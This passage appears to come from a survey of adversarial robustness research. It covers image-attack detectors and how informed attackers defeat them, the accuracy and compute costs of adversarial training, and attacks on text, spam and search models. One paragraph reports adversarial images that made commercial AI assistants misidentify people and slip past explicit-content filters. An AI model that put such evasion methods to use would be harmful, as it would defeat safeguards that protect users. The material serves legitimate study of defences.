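2. Make several simplified copies, for example by allowing fewer brightness levels or replacing each pixel with the median of a small patch.
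3. Classify each copy and add up the absolute differences between its label probabilities and the original ones. This gives a score from 0 to 2.
4. Reject the picture if the largest score is above a threshold that at most 5% of clean training pictures exceed.

Suppose a two-class network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.2 on a smoothed copy. The score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The CIFAR-10 threshold was about 1.14, so the detector would reject this picture.

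On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 84.5% of successful attacks at a false positive rate of 4.9%. A stricter threshold cut the false positive rate to 1.3%, but the detector then caught only 62% of successful attacks. Its AUC was 95.7%, but it caught just 21% of successful FGSM examples. Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM's changes are too large for mild smoothing to remove.

### Ten detectors against an informed attacker

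Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection schemes from seven papers against attackers who did not know there was a detector, attackers who knew everything about it, and attackers who knew its design but not its trained weights. They used their own attack, which searches for the smallest $\ell_2$ change that makes the network choose a particular wrong label.

To attack a classifier and a separate detector together, they merged them into one network with an extra class. If $Z_j$ are the classifier's scores and $D$ is the detector's score, positive for "attacked", the extra class gets the score

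$$(D + 1) \cdot \max_j Z_j.$$

Suppose the highest ordinary score is 10. With $D = 0.5$, the extra class scores 15, so the merged network rejects the picture. With $D = -0.5$, the extra class scores 5, so the network chooses an ordinary class. Any standard attack that makes the merged network choose a wrong ordinary class therefore fools both the classifier and the detector.

The table shows the results. The distances are average $\ell_2$ lengths of the changes.

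| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues), MNIST | 98.5% detected | Every attack succeeds; distance rises from 2.05 to 2.26 |
| Separate network that sees the picture, MNIST | 98% detected | Every attack succeeds; distance 2.31 |
| Network on internal features (Metzen and colleagues), CIFAR-10 | 81% detected, with 28% false positives | Defeated; distance rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
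| Principal components of the pixels | Works on MNIST, no effect on CIFAR-10 | Defeated by leaving the later components unchanged |
| Classifier that sees only the main principal components, MNIST | – | Easier to attack than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of internal features, first stage | 62% detected with 37% false positives on MNIST | Not needed |
| Statistical test on whole sets of pictures | Misses a set of 100 attacked digits | Not needed |
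| Density (Feinman and colleagues) | Works on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 | Defeated on MNIST; distance rises from 2.05 to 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty (Feinman and colleagues) | 75% detected on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% of attacks succeed; distance 3.68 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring before classification | Stops 80% of weak examples | Defeated with no increase in distance |

Several detectors failed even when the attacker didn't know about them, because their original tests had used weaker attacks. Metzen's detector had caught 99% of examples from simple attacks in Carlini and Wagner's reimplementation. Grosse and colleagues had reported that the statistical test could detect an attack from a set of 50 to 100 attacked digits, but on CIFAR-10 it missed even a set of 10,000 pictures attacked with the stronger method.

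Other detectors relied on quirks of the data. MNIST's images of handwritten digits have almost perfectly black borders, and the late principal components mostly describe those borders. One detector caught attacks because they slightly brightened border pixels, but an attacker can avoid changing those pixels. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no difference between clean and attacked pictures. The density measurement also failed there, since 80% of attacked pictures looked more typical of their predicted class than the originals did.

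Dropout uncertainty was the only detector that Carlini and Wagner did not regard as completely broken. Their first attack on it, which used a merged network, left 60% of examples detected. In the second, they searched for a change that worked on many random versions of the network at once, and this succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes had to be about five times as large as on an undefended network, but people still couldn't see them.

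Keeping the detector's weights secret hardly helped. Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of Grosse's network on one half of the MNIST training data and attacked it. The resulting images fooled a network trained on the other half 98% of the time. The success rate was the same as without the defence, and the changes to the images were only 4% larger.

These results do not cover every version of the detectors. Carlini and Wagner tested Metzen's basic detector, but not the one that Metzen's group had trained against an informed attacker.

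### Later retests

Feature squeezing was not among the ten, but it had similar problems. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes an attack that adds the squeezing score to its loss, so that it searches for inputs that are still misclassified after squeezing. The attack succeeded every time on an early version of the detector. When Xu and colleagues ran it on their final MNIST version, which had a much lower threshold, it succeeded on 68% of digits.

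They also pointed out that many of these changes were large enough to make the digits unrecognisable. When they clipped the changes to a budget of 0.3, the success rate was at most 1%. This is weak evidence of robustness, because clipping a change afterwards can spoil it, and an attack that stays within the budget from the start might find one that works. Without clipping, randomising the squeezing cut the success rate from 68% to 17%, but an attack on three squeezing settings at once raised it to about 47%. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that standard attacks with stronger settings could also get past the detector, with little visible distortion.

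Attacks on detectors later became more efficient. An attacker who adds the classifier's and detector's losses together has to choose how much weight to give each, and a poor choice uses up the allowed distortion on fooling one network but not the other. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) introduces an attack that instead targets one network at a time and removes the part of each step that would affect the other.

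For example, suppose a picture has two adjustable numbers, the classifier is easiest to fool by moving along $a = (2, 1)$, and the detector by moving along $b = (-1, 1)$. Moving along $a$ makes the detector more suspicious, because $a \cdot b = -1$. The attack subtracts the part of $a$ that lies along $b$:

$$a - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|b\|^2}\, b = (2, 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5).$$

A small step in this direction still pushes the input toward misclassification but barely changes the detector's score. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on four leading detection defences, and the detectors detected none of the examples.

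### A good detector implies a robust classifier

Tramèr proved a result that makes these failures unsurprising. Suppose a detector labels a picture $x$ correctly, and either correctly labels or rejects everything within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Anyone with unlimited computing time can then turn it into a classifier that never rejects and correctly labels everything within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$.

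The new classifier receives a picture $\hat{x}$ that an attacker has moved by at most $\varepsilon/2$ from $x$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the classifier returns the detector's label. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all pictures within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts and returns its label.

The search always finds a picture, because the clean picture $x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. If the search finds a different picture $x'$ first, the answer is still correct. The distance from $x$ to $x'$ is at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$, and within that distance of $x$ the detector never accepts a picture with a wrong label.

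Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. If valid messages are far enough apart to reveal a certain number of errors, the receiver can correct half that number by choosing the nearest valid message.

The classifier is impractical because it has to search too many pictures. For a detector with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the search covers changes of up to 4 brightness steps to each of 3,072 values, or as many as $9^{3072}$ pictures. A gradient search would be much faster, but it could miss the pictures the detector accepts.

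The theorem also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust up to $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector that is robust up to $\varepsilon$ by rejecting every picture within $\varepsilon/2$ of one that the classifier labels differently. The detector also rejects clean pictures on which the classifier isn't robust, which lowers clean accuracy. Both proofs need a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, so they don't apply to stickers and patches measured only by the number of neighbouring pixels they cover.

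### Testing a published claim

The theorem allows a quick check of any detection result by comparing its claimed accuracy with that of the best robust classifier at half the budget. Tramèr applies this check to a 2019 CIFAR-10 detector by Miller and colleagues. Tramèr calculates that the detector's published results imply a robust accuracy with rejection of at least 75% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45, but the best classifier available to Tramèr reached only 30%.

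If a paper gives only error rates, subtracting all three kinds of error from 100% still gives a lower bound on its claim. Another detector had 95% clean accuracy, missed at most 19% of attacks at an $\ell_2$ budget of 4, and rejected at most 20% of clean pictures. Its claim is therefore at least 100 − 5 − 19 − 20 = 56%, compared with 10% for the best classifier at a budget of 2. The true claim may be higher, because this sum counts some pictures twice.

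Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. Some of those implied classifiers would still set records. For example, Lee and colleagues claimed in 2018 that their detector achieved at least 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 20/255, which implies a classifier with 81% accuracy at up to 10/255. In July 2026, the best network that Bunzel found on RobustBench had 75.3% accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255, which are easier to resist.

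The check cannot prove a claim false, because the implied classifier needs an enormous search and nobody has built one. Perhaps slow classifiers can be much more robust than fast ones. Tramèr doubts this because robustness seemed to depend on the amount of data rather than computation, and his construction needs no extra data. Later results weaken that argument, since generated images and longer training made networks far more robust without any new real pictures. But that computation went into training, while the classifier in the theorem needs its extra computation at test time, using an existing detector. Most of the 12 papers had also tested only fixed attacks, which is a simpler explanation for their high figures.

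Passing the check is no proof of robustness either. It only means that the claim is no more surprising than existing results for classifiers.

### The case for detection

Under the theorem, detectors can still cover twice the perturbation budget that classifiers can. The same factor of two appears in proven results. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr compares a detector that has a certified robust accuracy of 37% at 8/255 with a classifier that has 39% at 4/255. Unlike the detector in the theorem, this one is fast enough to use. Where rejecting an input does little harm, doubling the budget could be worth the extra false alarms.

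Training can also build rejection into the classifier itself. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) attack each picture during training and also change the target probabilities. The target for a clean picture is the correct label, and it moves towards equal probabilities for all labels as the attack changes the picture more. At test time, the system rejects any input whose highest probability is below a threshold. The training is meant to keep the network unsure about changes that are larger than those it was trained on or measured in other norms, so that it rejects those too. An attacker who knows about the threshold would look for a change that gives a wrong label high confidence, so a fair test has to maximise that confidence directly. Tramèr's theorem applies to this design, as it does to any system that can reject inputs.

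Separate detectors can also benefit from stronger training. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) uses the same kind of min-max problem as adversarial training, but the developer updates the detector's weights. This continues the approach that raised the accuracy of Metzen's detector from near chance to over 70% under an informed attack.

Detectors can also reveal an attack before it succeeds. Feature squeezing flagged 22% of failed attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.9% of clean pictures. If each picture raised an alarm independently at these rates, ten failed attacks would raise at least one alarm 92% of the time, but so would ten pictures from an innocent user about 40% of the time. An operator would therefore have to look for repeated alarms instead of reacting to the first.

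Detecting an attacker's search only helps if the attacker runs it on the protected system. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026), the attackers ran ordinary PGD on publicly available image models and sent the finished pictures to commercial AI assistants. In tests of getting people misidentified and evading filters for explicit content, they succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time across six models. The assistants' operators would not have seen the search. An attacker can also check a picture first from a private account, and an operator would then have to connect those few test queries with the later attack.

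## What does adversarial training cost in accuracy and computation?

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images and takes several times as much computation as ordinary training. In Bunzel's 2026 survey, clean accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. More training data reduces the drop, but researchers disagree about whether more data could ever eliminate it. With a ten-step attack, each training step takes about nine times the usual computation.

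### The loss across 186 models

Papers on adversarial training rarely report the same network's clean accuracy without it. Bunzel collected that figure for 184 of 186 RobustBench models and subtracted it from each model's clean accuracy with adversarial training. The table shows the average differences in percentage points. The last column compares each model with the best undefended network of any design.

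| Data set and budget | Models | Same or similar design | Same design only | Best undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | −7.6 | −7.9 | −12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | −3.5 | −4.0 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | −17.5 | −14.0 | −29.5 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 | −8.5 | −17.9 |

About half of the matches (94 of 184) use a related design because nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the exact design. All 30 ImageNet matches are exact.

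The CIFAR-100 figure of 17.5 points is probably too high. Bunzel lists the most robust CIFAR-100 model at 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its match. The match must therefore have scored 95.34%, which is the stand-in network's accuracy on CIFAR-10. A typical wide network in the survey scores only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The average of 14.0 points for exact matches is more reliable, although it comes from only ten models.

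Other differences could hide part of the accuracy loss. About a quarter of the CIFAR models were trained with extra data, which would have helped an undefended network too. Even so, the largest gain over a matched network was only 0.4 points.

### A conflict that more data cannot remove

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TRADES, splits robust error into clean error and boundary error. Boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly until they are attacked. In the CIFAR-10 results of Mądry's group, PGD training cut boundary error from 91.7% to 41.5% but raised clean error from 4.8% to 12.7%.

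*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a problem in which no classifier can have small errors on both clean and attacked inputs. The inputs have the same form as in Tramèr and Boneh's problem, but the conflict arises with only one kind of attack. One strong feature matches the label with probability $p$, and each of $d$ weak features has an average of $\eta$ for class +1 and $-\eta$ for class −1.

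With $p = 0.95$, $d = 3{,}072$ and $\eta = 3/\sqrt d$ (about 0.054), the sign of the weak features' sum is right 99.9% of the time on clean inputs. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $2\eta$ can cut this to 0.1%, but cannot change the sign of the strong feature, which stays right 95% of the time.

To exceed 95% accuracy on clean inputs, a classifier has to follow the weak features when the strong one is wrong. In a clean input from class +1 with a misleading strong feature, the strong feature points to −1 and the weak ones lean towards +1. An attacked input from class −1 with a correct strong feature looks exactly the same, so any prediction the classifier makes is wrong for one of the two inputs.

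The misleading inputs make up 5% of clean inputs, while their lookalikes make up 95% of attacked ones. Each point of clean accuracy above 95% therefore costs 19 points of robust accuracy. In general, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1 - \delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

At 96% clean accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is 76%, and at 99% it is 19%. Unlimited data would not raise these limits, because the two kinds of input have identical distributions.

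### A conflict that comes from too little data

People recognise most attacked photographs, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust seems possible. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) make this argument in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* and offer another explanation for the accuracy lost in adversarial training. They show that adding correctly labelled examples can make a model worse when there are too few examples to determine all its weights.

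Suppose a linear model has three inputs and the true output equals the first, so the correct weights are $(1, 0, 0)$. The only training example is $(0, 0, 1)$, with output 0. Many weight vectors fit it, and training picks the shortest, $(0, 0, 0)$. Now the developer adds the example $(1, 1, 0)$ with its correct output of 1. The shortest weight vector that fits both examples is $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$.

The first weight has improved, but the second is now wrong. If the inputs are independent with mean zero, and the first two have variances of 1 and 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to $0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 10 = 2.75$. One more example, $(1, 0, 0)$ with output 1, would fix both weights and bring the error to zero.

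If something similar happens in neural networks, the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10. In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, however, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training pictures, most clearly on handwritten digits, but fell behind ordinary training when there were more. Both results are possible if the accuracy loss first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Min and colleagues that has this pattern for weak attacks. For attacks strong enough to change the true answer, the same work finds a conflict that persists with infinite data.

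Extra photographs also reduce the loss in clean accuracy. When Raghunathan and colleagues combined PGD training with Carmon's 500,000 unlabelled photographs, clean accuracy rose from 87.3% to 91.8%, and accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 45.8% to 58.5%. Ordinary training reached 95.2% clean accuracy without the photographs and 96.4% with them, so the gap between ordinary and PGD training shrank from 7.9 points to 4.6.

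The effect on accuracy also depends on the kind of distortion. When the researchers trained on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%.

Much of the early loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 was clearly avoidable, since later networks improved on both measures. It is less clear whether all of it is avoidable at a budget of 8/255. The argument from human vision assumes that the attack leaves the label correct, but Bartoldson and colleagues found that the label was no longer correct for about 7% of test pictures attacked through their best network.

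### A conflict in the training target

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) traces part of the conflict between robustness and accuracy to the objective that Mądry's group introduced. That objective rewards a network for giving the same probabilities everywhere within the budget, even where the true probabilities vary. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 for one picture and 0.7 for a slightly altered version. A network that outputs these numbers is as accurate as possible, but the objective penalises it for lowering the probability to 0.7.

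Pang and colleagues propose comparing the network's output on the altered picture with the true probabilities for that altered picture. Nobody knows these for real photographs, but the triangle inequality gives an upper limit on the error. The output on the altered picture is at most as far from the truth there as

- its distance from the truth for the original picture, plus
- the distance between the two truths.

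The second distance does not depend on the weights, so training only has to reduce the first. This argument requires a true distance, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is not one. In practice, Pang and colleagues replace the divergence with the squared difference between probabilities and prove a similar limit for it.

With TRADES on an 18-layer network, the new loss raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.5% to 83.5%, while accuracy under AutoAttack went from 49.1% to 49.4%. On a network with 267 million weights and a million generated images, clean accuracy rose from 86.9% to 88.6% with almost the same robust accuracy. The second comparison also used a smaller $\beta$, the weight on the stability term. In a separate test, lowering $\beta$ from 6 to 3 alone raised clean accuracy by two points, so the new loss may account for little of the gain. Pang and colleagues accept that some conflict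 remains when data are limited.

### Adversarial examples that raise clean accuracy

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, used adversarial examples to make a network more accurate on clean pictures. Training only on adversarial examples caused the usual drop in accuracy, with EfficientNet-B3, a medium-sized ImageNet network, scoring 78.2% instead of the 81.7% it reached after ordinary training. Xie and colleagues suspected that the network's normalisation layers caused the drop, because the mean and spread these layers rely on differ between clean and attacked pictures.

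Their method, AdvProp, gives attacked pictures their own normalisation layers:

1. Attack a batch of clean pictures, using the extra normalisation layers to calculate the gradients. The budget is at most 4 brightness steps.
2. Run the clean pictures through the main normalisation layers and the attacked ones through the extra layers. The two groups share all other weights.
3. Add the two losses and update the network.
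4. After training, throw the extra layers away.

AdvProp raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7 from 84.5% to 85.2% and lowered its mean corruption error on ImageNet-C by 6.5 points. Clean accuracy rose by at least 0.6 points for networks larger than EfficientNet-B4 and by at most 0.4 for smaller ones. This fits the view that adversarial examples can work like data augmentation, since large networks are the most prone to overfitting. The finished network classifies every picture with the layers tuned to clean pictures, so it is not a substitute for one defended against adversarial attacks.

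The extra accuracy takes a lot of extra training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that shortening AdvProp to use only as much computation as ordinary training severely reduced its accuracy, and proposes a more efficient version.

### Combining a robust and an ordinary classifier

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, avoid retraining by averaging the outputs of two finished networks, one ordinary and one robust. If $g_i$ and $h_i$ are the probabilities that these two networks give to label $i$, the combined probability is

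$$(1-\alpha)\, g_i + \alpha\, h_i,$$

with $\alpha$ at least one half. The method works because robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack.

Bai and colleagues first convert the ordinary network's output to a probability of 1 for its chosen label and 0 for the rest. For the robust network to change the combined prediction, the probability it gives its own label must exceed the probability it gives the ordinary network's label by more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the required difference is 0.67.

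Suppose the robust network misclassifies a clean picture of a dog, giving "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.3. "Cat" leads by only 0.2, so the ordinary network's correct answer, "dog", wins. Now suppose an attack makes the ordinary network answer "cat", while the robust network still gives "dog" 0.85 and "cat" 0.05. "Dog" leads by 0.8, so the robust network's answer wins. A formula with three adjustable numbers widens the gap between the robust network's confident and unconfident answers, so that more pictures fall on the right side of the threshold.

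On CIFAR-100, the combination's clean accuracy was 7.86 points higher than that of the best single robust model, and its robust accuracy was only 0.87 points lower. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy of 95.2% was the closest to that of the best undefended network among all the $\ell_\infty$ models in Bunzel's survey. Turning the ordinary network's output into a vote removes its gradient, which could make a standard test misleading, so Bai and colleagues added attacks designed for the combined system. The combination still needs extra computation because every picture has to pass through two networks.

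*Robust Alignment*, a 2026 method by Wang and colleagues, uses smaller attacks on borderline pictures. They report that it balances clean and robust accuracy better than 14 related methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They tested networks of up to 36 million weights, so the results don't show how much it would improve the largest ones.

### Some classes lose much more than others

Average robust accuracy can hide a class that has almost no protection. *GF-Score* (2026) cites a finding by Benz and colleagues that robust accuracy can differ by more than 30 points between classes, and later work that found the pattern to be systematic. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) describes results by Ma and colleagues showing that larger perturbation budgets widen the gap between classes.

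One likely reason is that some classes look more alike than others. A cat looks more like a dog than a truck, so an attacker can change a picture of a cat less to make the model label it a dog. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) adds that adversarial training minimises the average loss over all pictures, so the developer cannot control how the errors are spread across classes.

Most remedies for uneven performance across classes treat the classes differently during training. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) lists methods that change each class's weight in the loss or its attack budget, and one that trains directly for the worst class. Improving accuracy on cats may lower it on dogs, so a fair comparison of these methods needs both average and worst-class accuracy.

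### Counting the computation

Bartoldson and colleagues count computation in forward passes, each of which is one run of the network on one picture. Calculating the gradient for the weights takes about two more passes, so an ordinary training step takes three. An attack needs only the gradient for the picture, which takes about one. The table shows their count for TRADES with a ten-step attack.

| Part of the training step | Cost in forward passes |
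|---|---|
| Clean prediction for the attack to compare with | 1 |
| Ten attack steps, each with a forward pass and a picture gradient | 20 |
| Predictions for the clean and attacked pictures | 2 |
| Weight gradient for both pictures | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

The total is nine times the computation of an ordinary step. By the same count, seven-step PGD training on attacked pictures alone takes as much computation as 17 forward passes, nearly six times as much as ordinary training. One-step training takes as much as five forward passes, or 1.7 times as much as ordinary training, which explains its appeal despite the risk of sudden collapse.

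The strongest networks also need far more training steps. Bartoldson's best network has 366 million weights and trained on 500 million pictures, counting repeats. By the paper's formula, that took about $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or roughly 40 days on one graphics processor at the speed used in the paper's estimates. The same method gives about $4 \times 10^{22}$ operations for Llama 7B, an early language model with 6.7 billion weights. Training a network to sort tiny pictures into ten classes therefore took about one twenty-eighth as much computation as training a model that can write text.

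Once trained, a single robust network runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same size. Developers can get a faster network by making it smaller and training it on more pictures to compensate. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that halving the size of a well-proportioned network in this way adds only about 10% to the training computation.

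## Does the method work for text, speech and malware?

Training on distorted inputs also helps with text, speech and malware, but the protection is often narrow. One reading model was trained to handle misleading sentences at the end of a paragraph, but it failed almost as badly as before when researchers moved them to the beginning. It is also harder to define which changes an attacker may make outside images, because one new word can reverse the meaning of a sentence and one new byte can stop a program from running.

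### Allowed changes to a sentence

An attacker can't take a small step along the gradient in text, because there is no word halfway between "cat" and "dog", whereas a colour value in an image can move from 120 to 121. Limiting the number of changed words also doesn't guarantee that the label stays correct. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, point out that changing a name and a date in a sentence keeps most of its words but changes the fact it states.

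The gradient can still help an attacker choose a replacement. A text network represents each word by a vector, a list of numbers that it learned in training. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to one word's vector, replacing vector $v$ by $v'$ changes the loss by about

$$g \cdot (v' - v).$$

With $g = (2, -1)$ and $v = (1, 1)$, a candidate word at $(1.5, 1)$ raises the loss by about 1, while one at $(1, 2)$ lowers it by about 1. The estimate is rough because words can lie far apart. *destroR* (2025) describes HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose replacements, and TextFooler, which works without gradients. TextFooler ranks the words of a text by their importance to the prediction, then tries synonyms for the most important ones.

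Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, set four limits on such attacks:

- A sentence-comparison network must rate the new text at least 0.84 in similarity to the original.
- Each word has at most 50 possible replacements.
- The attacker may change at most 30% of the words in a news item, or 10% in a film review. That is about 13 words of an average news item and 20 of an average review.
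- The attacker may query the classifier at most 50 times per word of the text.

An attacker who replaces five given words, with 50 options for each, can choose from more than 300 million versions. Some may have a different meaning even if they meet every limit, because the similarity rating is only another network's estimate.

### Translating scrambled and misspelt words

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, trained networks to translate TED talks into English from distorted French, German and Czech. They shuffled the letters of each word, replaced one letter per word with its neighbour on the keyboard, or inserted real misspellings from collections such as Wikipedia's edit history. This was random augmentation, because they did not search for the most harmful distortion.

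The table shows their results for French in BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Trained on | Clean text | Shuffled letters | Keyboard typos | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 42.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Shuffled letters | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.5 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Human errors | 28.8 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
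| A mixture of all three | 37.0 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Training on one kind of error gave almost no protection against the others, while training on the mixture protected against all three. When two distortions were related, training on the heavier one also protected against the lighter one. A network trained on fully shuffled words scored 39.5 on words with only two neighbouring letters swapped, but one trained on such swaps scored 2.7 on fully shuffled words.

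Artificial errors were a poor substitute for human ones. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the human errors in German and found that 34% came from the sound of the word and 32% were missing letters. Their artificial noise included neither kind. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports more success with a different mixture of four kinds of typo. Training on this mixture raised the score from 12.5 to 23.3 on German text with as many human errors as possible, which recovered about half of the loss. It recovered only a fifth of the loss in Czech and made no significant difference on MTNT, a test built from Reddit comments.

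### Distracting sentences in reading comprehension

Jia and Liang added a misleading sentence to paragraphs from SQuAD, leaving the original text intact. SQuAD is a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which the answer is always a phrase from the paragraph.

1. Change the meaning of the question. In "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
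2. Choose a fake answer, such as "Central Park".
3. Combine them into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Pay people to correct the grammar and reject any sentence that contradicts the right answer.
5. Add each remaining sentence to the end of the paragraph in turn, and keep the one that produces the worst answer.

Across sixteen models, the average F1 score, which measures the overlap between the given and correct answers, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 when the paragraph contained one randomly chosen sentence of this kind.

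Jia and Liang then trained a model called BiDAF on the original paragraphs plus copies with uncorrected sentences from step 3. Its score under attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4, and its score on clean paragraphs fell by less than a point. But when they moved the added sentence to the beginning and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the ordinary one. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. An image network that infers the label from FGSM's predictable changes takes a similar shortcut.

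Jia and Liang generated the training sentences in advance because running the full attack on every training example would have taken too much computation. Their result therefore shows the danger of training on sentences generated by a fixed procedure, but not what running a new attack at every step would have achieved.

### Changing word vectors instead of words

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, avoid the choice of replacement words by altering the word vectors directly. Vectors are continuous, so PGD works on them much as it does on pictures. Each attack step also yields the gradient for the weights at almost no extra cost. Zhu and colleagues average these gradients over $K$ steps before updating the weights:

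$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{K} \sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \nabla_\theta L(\theta, X + \delta_t, y),$$

where $X$ holds the sentence's word vectors and $\delta_t$ is the change after $t$ steps.

FreeLB made language models better at their ordinary tasks. It raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tests, from 78.3 to 79.4, and the larger RoBERTa model's from 88.5 to 88.8. Zhu and colleagues measured robustness only against changes to the word vectors. They call their attacker strictly stronger than one who edits text, since it can make changes that no real word would produce. But they allow only small changes, and replacing a word can move its vector much further.

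Li and colleagues tested FreeLB against attacks that replace real words or letters. They also tested a version with more attack steps and no limit on the vector change. The table compares the two versions with ordinary training and with adding ready-made adversarial texts to the training set.

| Training of BERT | News, clean | News, TextFooler | News, BERT-Attack | Film reviews, clean | Film reviews, TextFooler |
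|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% |
| Ready-made adversarial texts | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% |
| FreeLB without the limit | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% |

BERT-Attack uses a language model to suggest replacement words. FreeLB's gain held against these word attacks even though its training included no altered words. Removing the limit helped greatly against TextFooler but not against BERT-Attack on news, where the two-point difference on 1,000 texts is within sampling error.

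Defences that train with a synonym list gave less protection when the attacker used a different one. Li and colleagues tested SAFER, which classifies many copies of a text, each with randomly substituted synonyms. Its accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 46.6% when it shared the attacker's list and 31.8% when it did not. Two other defences lost 11 and 16 percentage points when the lists differed.

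The evaluation could also make a defence look stronger than it was. When SAFER combined its predictions by majority vote instead of averaging the scores, accuracy rose from 31.8% to 78.6%. Li and colleagues attribute much of this increase to the attack, which relies on gradual changes in the score that a vote hides. The vote may therefore work much like gradient masking. Li and colleagues recommend testing with averaged scores.

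### Spam filters and search engines

Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, also required altered messages in the allowed set to survive delivery by a phone network. Their BERT filter caught 99.0% of unaltered spam, but only 41.3% when the sender replaced letters with look-alikes from other alphabets. Training on messages with inserted or invisible characters raised the latter figure to 79.7%. A filter trained on every attack, including look-alike letters, reached 99.5%.

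On five other kinds of letter and word edit that it had not seen, the partly trained filter came within 2.3 points of the fully trained one. This is weak evidence of transfer, because the ordinary filter already caught 94–97% of those messages. The improvement on look-alike letters is stronger evidence, because it was about two thirds of the possible gain. But Salman and colleagues altered only spam for training, so the filter may simply have learned that strange characters indicate spam. It could then block honest senders who mix alphabets. With full training, the share of legitimate messages that the filter blocked rose from 0.3% to 0.8%.

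Detectors can fail even when their developers know the exact attack. In *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), a contest to detect machine-written text, entrants had the code for the attacks. They easily handled tricks such as extra spaces, but scores were only 49.2% for look-alike letters, 60.6% for paraphrases and 61.3% for synonyms. The organisers note that a program could convert look-alike letters back before classification, but paraphrases and synonyms have no such simple fix.

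Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, compared several kinds of training on models that rank search results. One attacker edited an irrelevant passage, up to 512 times, until it ranked first. Another inserted an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and succeeded if the passage's score rose.

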